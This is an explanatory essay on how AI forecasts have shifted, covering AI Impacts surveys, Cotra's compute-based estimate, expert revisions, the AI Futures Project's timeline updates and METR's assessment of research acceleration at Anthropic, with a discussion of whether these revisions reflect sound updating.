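Mathematics is well suited to reasoning training because a program can check whether an answer is right. If a model solves a hard problem in 2% of its attempts, it has a 73% chance of succeeding at least once in 64 attempts. A program can pick out the successful attempt, and training makes that kind of reasoning more likely. The developer then moves on to harder problems. Nobody has to read the attempts, so the model can have as much practice as the developer can pay for.

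DeepMind trained AlphaProof on about 80 million mathematical statements written in Lean, a language whose software checks the proofs. While working on a difficult problem, AlphaProof creates millions of similar ones and learns from trying to solve them. AlphaEvolve, another DeepMind system, uses a related method without formal proofs. A language model writes many programs that construct possible solutions, the system keeps the 10% that score best, and the model tries to improve on those. On 67 problems, AlphaEvolve mostly matched the best known solutions and beat some of them.

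The advantage shrinks quickly if the checking is unreliable. Suppose the model is right in 20 attempts out of 1,000, and the checker passes all of these but also 5% of the wrong ones. The checker then passes 49 wrong answers, so about 70% of the rewarded attempts are wrong. People who judge business plans or legal advice may well make mistakes more often than this checker, and the results of a medical treatment may take years to appear. Fast progress in mathematics is therefore not a good reason to expect equally fast progress in these fields. Programming is a closer comparison because software often comes with tests, though the faulty problems in SWE-bench Verified show that tests can be wrong.

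Some of the reasoning models' skill seems to carry over to work where a computer can't check every step. Gemini Deep Think wrote its Olympiad proofs in ordinary language, and people had to mark them. But experts can usually agree on whether a short proof is right, which is not true of a plan for a new company.

Checkable answers can't fully explain the progress, because mathematical answers were just as easy to check in 2021, when forecasters expected so little. Researchers still had to develop reasoning training, and companies had to decide that mathematics was worth the money. Few had invested in it when Christiano and Yudkowsky made their bet, but by 2026 OpenAI was running 10,000 agents on one problem. AI can also do mathematics without a laboratory, whereas experiments in biology have to wait for cells to grow.

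Even within mathematics, AI has done less well at work that no program can check. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said in September that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper "doesn't teach us much" and needed serious rewriting. James Maynard, a Fields medalist at Oxford, was excited by the Riemann proof but noted that nobody fully understood it yet. Lean can verify 17 million lines without making them easier to understand, and a model rewarded only for correct proofs gets no practice in explaining them.

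## 2016 to 2026: how experts moved their dates

The forecast that a machine would solve a famous open problem in about 2054 came from the fourth in a series of surveys of AI researchers that AI Impacts began in 2016. Every round has also asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. It is too early to score the HLMI forecasts, but we can look at how the dates have moved and whether people had good reasons for moving them.

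### Four surveys

AI Impacts emails its surveys to researchers who have recently published at leading machine-learning venues. The questions have hardly changed, according to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, so answers from different years are roughly comparable.

| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | 50% year for HLMI | Years away | 50% year for full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
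| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 45 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2059 | 37 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 (after exclusions) | 10% | 2042 | 18 | 2098 |

The latest results appeared in September 2026, and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) compares their HLMI date with the three earlier ones. Each respondent gives three points, such as the years by which HLMI has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve through each person's points, averages the curves, and uses the year in which the average reaches 50% as the HLMI date, so the date isn't a typical respondent's answer. The average curve is very wide. In the 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), it reaches 10% by 2027 and 50% in 2047.

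The date experts gave for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) hardly moved between 2016 and 2022. It then moved 12 years earlier in a little over a year, during which ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared, and another five years earlier by the end of 2024. Alexander suspected that people answering the milestone questions named whatever number of years away sounded reasonable, but that can't fully explain the HLMI forecasts, because that number has fallen from 45 to 18.

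Some of the movement could still come from changes in who replied, since the response rate has halved. Sarma and colleagues warn that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field. But Portfolio reports that the latest sample probably has too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues AI Impacts draws on. Company researchers and academics seem to hold different views. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 and found academics more sceptical about explosive growth than staff at the leading laboratories.

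### Every task, or every job

The full automation dates in the last column of the table should be no later than the HLMI dates. AI Impacts asks some respondents when machines will be able to do every task (HLMI), and others when machines will be able to do every occupation (full automation). A job is a bundle of tasks, so machines that do every task better and more cheaply could do every job. Yet respondents put full automation 56 years after HLMI in the latest survey, and 105 years after it in 2022. Between 2016 and 2022, the HLMI date moved two years earlier, while the full automation date moved 26 years later.

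The survey's researchers don't know why the gap is so large. One possible reason is that the question about occupations has respondents consider particular jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, and then name one that would be among the last to be automated. Having just thought of the hardest job to automate, they may well give a later date for all jobs. The change of wording shifts the answer several times as much as eight years of progress did. In 2016, answers also varied by region, with respondents from Asia expecting HLMI in 30 years and those from North America in 74.

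Experts can give earlier dates when the definition is looser. Cybernews, a technology news site, surveyed 103 researchers in October 2026 and defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not trained for. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22% thought it already existed and another 24% expected it within two years. The sample is small, and these researchers may differ from those who answer AI Impacts' surveys. Their replies don't contradict a date of 2042 for machines that do everything better and more cheaply than people.

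### A date worked out from the brain

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, who later wrote *Language models surprised us*, tried to calculate a date instead of asking people for one. Her draft report for Open Philanthropy, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, was about transformative AI, which means AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The calculation has four parts:

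1. Estimate how much compute it would take to train such a system with the algorithms of 2020.
2. Estimate how fast better algorithms will reduce that amount.
3. Estimate how much compute the biggest spender will be able to buy each year.
4. For any given year, find the chance that the compute somebody can buy exceeds the compute the training needs.

Cotra used the brain in the first step. If a brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, and a person takes about 10^9 seconds (32 years) to grow up and learn a profession, then a person's education takes about 10^24 operations. Cotra gave that figure little weight, because evolution had already shaped much of the brain's ability before birth. At the other extreme, all the nervous systems in the history of animal life may have performed about 10^41 operations. She gave the most weight to estimates in between, which put training a network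 about as capable as a brain at somewhere around 10^30 to 10^36 operations. The number depends on how long the network has to act before its performance can be measured. A prediction of the next word can be checked at once, but decisions about running a company might take years to assess.

In August 2022 she moved her median from about 2050 to about 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030 and 35% by 2036. She now thought that AI able to automate AI research would be enough, because it would soon lead to the rest. She had also become more willing to believe that training on short tasks, which takes less compute, could produce skill at long ones. And scaling had kept working for two more years without a clear failure, sometimes faster than she had expected. The first two reasons came mostly from thinking harder about the question, and only the third was new evidence.

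Eliezer Yudkowsky had objected in 2021 that the amount of computation in a brain is weak evidence about a machine built on different principles. He pointed out that the roboticist Hans Moravec had used a similar comparison in 1988 to forecast human-level machines by about 2010. The objection is sound as far as the exact numbers go, but Cotra's model also shows which assumptions matter. Her forecast depends heavily on the speed of algorithmic progress, which has nothing to do with brains. She had expected better algorithms to halve the compute needed every two or three years. *Over eight months of progress in two*, a forum analysis of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, speculates that the company trained it with about 10^27 operations. At Cotra's rate, 10^27 operations in 2026 are worth about 5 × 10^27 in 2020 terms. If the halving takes eight months, as researchers at Epoch AI estimated in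 2024 for language models, the same operations are worth about 5 × 10^29, close to the bottom of her main range.

### After GPT-4

Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 and told the New York Times that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away, or further. He now said 5 to 20 years, without much confidence. His main reason was that GPT-4 stored hundreds of times more facts than any person knows, though he believed it had at most a trillion connections and a human brain has about 100 trillion. He concluded that backpropagation might be a better learning method than whatever the brain uses. He also noted that many copies of a network can learn different things and share them immediately, which people can't do.

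Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun, told a United States Senate subcommittee that July that he and Hinton had once expected human-level AI to take decades or even centuries, but now thought it might come within a few years or a couple of decades. Bengio had worked for years on what networks lacked, especially slow, deliberate reasoning, and after ChatGPT he thought a few more advances might supply it. Reasoning training arrived the following year, so his argument has held up well, though this doesn't prove his forecast right.

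The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter changed his mind most completely. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) he predicted that a program able to beat anyone at chess would need general intelligence, and might say it was bored with chess. In June 2022 he and a colleague showed in The Economist how GPT-3 answered nonsense questions. Asked when the Golden Gate Bridge was carried across Egypt for the second time, it gave a date. A year later he said in an interview that his core beliefs were collapsing. At an accelerating pace, computers had come to do things he had thought out of reach, from Go to translation and fluent conversation. It also troubled him that a network in which signals travel in only one direction could do so much, since he had long argued that minds depend on loops.

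Hinton's and Bengio's arguments give reasons to expect human-level AI sooner, but they don't determine how much sooner. A forecast of "five to 20 years" from 2023 covers 2028 to 2043. Journalists also had much more reason to quote famous people who had changed their minds than those who had not. LeCun saw the same systems and kept his view that language models were the wrong route.

### Later as well as earlier

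Metaculus forecasters, by contrast, moved their dates later after 2024. Their median for the "first general AI system" had fallen by decades since 2020, to around 2031 at the start of 2025, but was around 2033 in early 2026. To qualify, a single system must pass a two-hour conversation test with expert judges, do well on MMLU and programming problems, and build a complicated model car from a kit. Progress in mathematics does little to help a robot build a model car, so the date can move later even while language models improve quickly.

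The Forecasting Research Institute's panel also used a strict definition. In April and May 2026, the institute asked when a commercial system would outperform a top-10% professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. The experts' 25th to 75th percentile range was 2039 to 2065.

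These dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100 and that most panel members agree it has, which the experts gave an 80% chance. The overall probability therefore reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065. That puts the median expert's unconditional date at about 2057, although combining medians from separate questions is only approximate. The experts were also forecasting what a panel would say, which may differ from what happens. According to comments on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute corrected an earlier report that had confused the two by presenting the share of panellists who would choose a scenario as the scenario's probability.

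The same panel had also come to expect AI to matter more. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, the institute asked how much AI will matter by 2040, on a scale where credit cards rate 7, electricity 8 and agriculture 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About 15% of participants raised their answer by more than a point, and 11% lowered it by more than a point. Panellists can consistently expect AI to rival electricity by 2040 but not to match the best professionals in every office job until mid-century, provided they think the last few occupations will take AI a long time to master.

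Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has steadily moved his date for AGI closer. He told Axios in December 2025 that it was five to ten years away, or 2030 to 2035. By May 2026 he was suggesting around 2030, perhaps sooner, and later he told the Wall Street Journal's magazine that it could come in 2028 or 2029. According to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, part of his growing confidence came from progress with AI agents. In an April interview, however, he had named learning from new experience, memory and consistent reasoning as problems researchers still had to solve. He also admitted that he had chosen some of his urgent language to make governments and the public take the subject seriously, so his dates may partly serve the same purpose.

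### The AI Futures Project

Few forecasters have published as many revisions as the *AI 2027* group, whose dates have moved both earlier and later. When *AI 2027* came out, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028, a year later than in the story. By November 2025 he was saying around 2030, because events were moving more slowly than the story had predicted.

The group then switched to narrower milestones. It counts AI as an automated coder when a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. It counts AI as a superhuman AI researcher, roughly, when a company would rather have AI do all its AI research than have the best human researchers do it without AI.

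| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | early 2030s |
| November 2025 | AGI | about 2030 | – |
| January 2026 | Automated coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | before 2029 | about 2030 |
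| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) attributed the April revision mostly to METR's time horizons. Kokotajlo and Lifland had both thought the horizon doubled every five and a half months. After METR's new measurements, Kokotajlo changed his estimate to four months and Lifland changed his to four and a half. Kokotajlo was also so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 that he lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon an automated coder would need from three years of work to one.

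By a simple calculation, the new measurements brought the date about 18 months closer and the change of judgement another six. The longest 80% horizon that April was about an hour and a half. Reaching the earlier requirement of three working years, or about 6,000 hours, takes about 12 doublings, which is 66 months at the old rate and 48 at the new one. Cutting the requirement to one year removes about one and a half doublings, leaving 41 or 42 months. The group's own model gives earlier dates than this because it allows the doubling to speed up.

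In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added a method that doesn't use time horizons (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). They start from uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers, so an uplift of 1 means no help. They assume that the excess over 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 at the time, that the excess doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would mean an uplift of 20. On those estimates, the excess must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

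The starting value is the weak point. METR had measured an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, but it thought the study was biased downwards because programmers who found AI most useful were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees, asked in April, had reported an average of 4. With the other two numbers unchanged, a starting value of 1.2 gives an automated coder in about May 2029, and a value of 4 gives September 2027. Lifland and his colleagues were encouraged that this method, the time horizons and a third method based on revenue gave similar dates. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but the same few people chose the inputs to all three methods.

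### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The November revision had a different cause. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff worked at Anthropic with access to internal data, to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research. They did the equivalent of two and a half full-time jobs and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

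METR's published report mainly compares how fast Anthropic's models climbed the company's version of Epoch AI's capability scale before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The later data included models that Anthropic had not released. From all their evidence, most METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They said they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

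METR judged that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration came from the use of AI, though it did not measure this. It was confident that training compute had not started growing faster, which removes one rival explanation, but it thought other causes had played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff said AI mostly assisted them and made few fully independent contributions. In informal polls on the company's messaging system, they estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered these polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company equally fast. If AI makes half of someone's work 12 times as fast and leaves the other half unchanged, the work as a whole goes only about 1.8 times as fast.

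Outsiders can check very little of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and the company had the right to remove anything that wasn't public. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR added that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended them as preventing a "roadmap for others to go faster".

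*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares Anthropic's earlier, more modest public account with the private version that METR read. In August the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private report, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. The public statement was literally correct, but most readers would have imagined a figure well below 1.97.

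### From a factor of two to 2027

The AI Futures Project moved its dates five days after METR published its findings, which influenced the forecasters more than anything else. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028.

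They first worked out how much faster Anthropic was moving because of AI alone. The index had accelerated from 1 to 1.9, and they attributed 80% of the extra 0.9 to AI. That is about 0.7, which put the speed with AI alone at 1.7. In August even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive in the group, had given less than a 4% chance of a figure that high by November. The story in *AI 2027* doesn't reach 1.7 until five months later.

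They then used several methods to get a date. The simplest extend a recent trend, such as the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI handles at each level of independence, and give dates between July 2027 and the middle of 2028. Another method keeps only the runs of the group's model in which AI speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026. Half of those runs produce a superhuman AI researcher by February 2027. When the runs must also show a speed-up by a factor of 1.2 in May 2026, the date moves later. They published quickly, warned that the modelling might contain errors, and had no firm explanation of why their August model had been wrong.

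METR's estimate is uncertain, so the input of 1.7 is too. With the same 80% share, a total acceleration of 1.3 gives 1.24, which would not have surprised anyone much, while an acceleration of 3 gives 2.6. Keeping only the runs that match 1.7 treats a disputed estimate almost as if it were a direct measurement. Suppose someone starts with a 4% chance that the true figure is at least 1.7, and METR's findings are five times as likely if it is. The chance rises only to 17%. If the findings are 20 times as likely, it rises to 45%. Anyone who doubted the August model should have started above 4%, so for them 17% and 45% are lower limits. Judging whether METR's evidence deserves a factor of 5 or 20 requires seeing it, but Anthropic removed most of it.

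### Objections

The factor of 1.9 depends on METR's method and on which models it included. Other reasonable methods gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Anthropic may have recorded its early models' scores as lower than they should have been. If that made the earlier rate look about a quarter lower than it was, it would be enough to turn 1.4 into 1.9. METR's other explanation is that Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than its rivals do. Naam thinks much of the public acceleration came from Anthropic catching up with the leaders, which can happen without the whole field speeding up.

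METR listed similar doubts itself. The index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, and the acceleration may be smaller on other work. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast by comparison. But METR thought it might equally have underestimated the change, because some growth rates had risen again recently and the index had sometimes understated the models' practical effects.

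Higher spending may explain some of the speedup that METR attributed to AI. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. This is compatible with METR's finding, because METR ruled out only faster growth in training compute, and a company can also spend more on staff, data and experiments. Imas and Garicano leave open how much of the gain came from AI, and some of the extra spending pays for AI agents, so the two causes are hard to separate. A change in method may also have contributed. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models.

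OpenAI's results are harder to reconcile with METR's view. Two weeks after METR's report, OpenAI published data on its own research and found only a small increase in its rate of progress on a similar measure, according to Mother Jones. OpenAI's researchers also use AI agents heavily, so if AI assistance were enough to double the pace at Anthropic, it is odd that it did so little at OpenAI. Anthropic might use its agents better, or it might have started from a slower pace.

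Critics have also questioned METR's independence. METR takes no money from AI companies, but it can see only what they allow. It disclosed that one of the report's co-authors received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the project. None of this suggests that METR bent its conclusions, and a finding that a company's research is speeding up dangerously is unlikely to benefit that company. But it is a reason for a second team to examine the same data.

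### Do these moves look like sound updating?

A forecaster who expects to raise her probability next month should raise it now, because today's probability should equal the average of the ones she might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. Suppose she gives a milestone a 30% chance of happening by the end of 2028, and an upcoming report has a one-in-four chance of raising her estimate to 60%. In the other three cases, her estimate has to fall to 20%, since a quarter of 60 plus three quarters of 20 is 30. If she nearly always revises in the same direction, she has probably been giving too little weight to what she already knew.

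Forecast dates need more care than probabilities, because time passes between forecasts. If an event has a constant 5% chance of happening each year, the median wait is about 13 and a half years, however long people have already waited. A forecaster who learns nothing except that the event hasn't happened yet should therefore postpone her median date by a year every year. If she keeps the date fixed, she has in effect seen evidence that the event will come sooner than she would otherwise expect.

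By that standard, the AI Impacts series suggests that researchers updated too slowly. All three revisions brought the HLMI date closer, by 2, 12 and 5 years. Three moves in the same direction are weak evidence, since three coin tosses all come up heads one time in eight. Different people also answered each time, so the group's answer could shift without anyone changing their mind. The revisions weren't responses to three independent pieces of news either, because ChatGPT and its successors caused most of the movement after 2022.

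Hassabis is a clearer case, since he told the magazine that he was "updating nearer and nearer". If he can see that pattern in his own forecasts, he should allow for it in the next one, unless he thinks the pattern has ended. One way to get into this position is to choose numbers halfway between a slow trend and a fast one, as Todd admitted doing. The AI Futures Project did something similar in April, when Kokotajlo and Lifland moved only part of the way to METR's estimate of about three months for the recent doubling time. Compromising is sensible while both trends are plausible, but if the faster one turns out to be right, the forecaster will have to move in the same direction again.

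The blogger thezvi criticizes the reaction to METR in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Many people, including METR's own team, had not expected a large acceleration, even though Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 six weeks earlier, followed by one of 1.7, and its staff had been warning about the pace for months. In a later post, thezvi writes that people should have made many of these changes long before, but worries that some now go too far by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the most likely outcome. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

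Forecasters can also overreact to news. The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin showed that if a forecaster updates correctly until a question is settled, the squares of all her changes in probability will add up, on average, to p(1 − p), where p is her first probability. Starting from 30%, the expected total is 0.21. Someone who goes from 30% to 70%, back to 30% and up to 70% again has already reached a total of 0.48 and probably reacts too strongly to each piece of news. Kokotajlo's medians moved later in 2025 and earlier three times in 2026, but the test can't show whether that was too much movement, too little or about right, because the medians are dates for three different milestones. The test needs a series of probabilities for one fixed event, such as an automated coder by the end of 2028.

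A run of revisions in one direction can also be sound. A forecaster may think there is a small chance each month that progress will stall. Each month that it doesn't, her probability of the goal being reached rises slightly, and if it does, her probability falls sharply. Whether she looks slow or prescient depends on whether someone checks her forecasts before or after the stall. Hassabis and the surveyed researchers could defend their revisions this way, but only if they can name what would have moved their forecasts sharply the other way.

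The forecast for 2027 can soon be checked, but it applies only if nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already asked the industry to slow down when METR was collecting its data. If companies do slow down and no superhuman AI researcher appears, the forecasters can say that their condition was not met, but critics can reply that progress would have fallen short anyway. Lifland and his colleagues could settle much of that argument in advance by stating how large a slowdown would break their condition.
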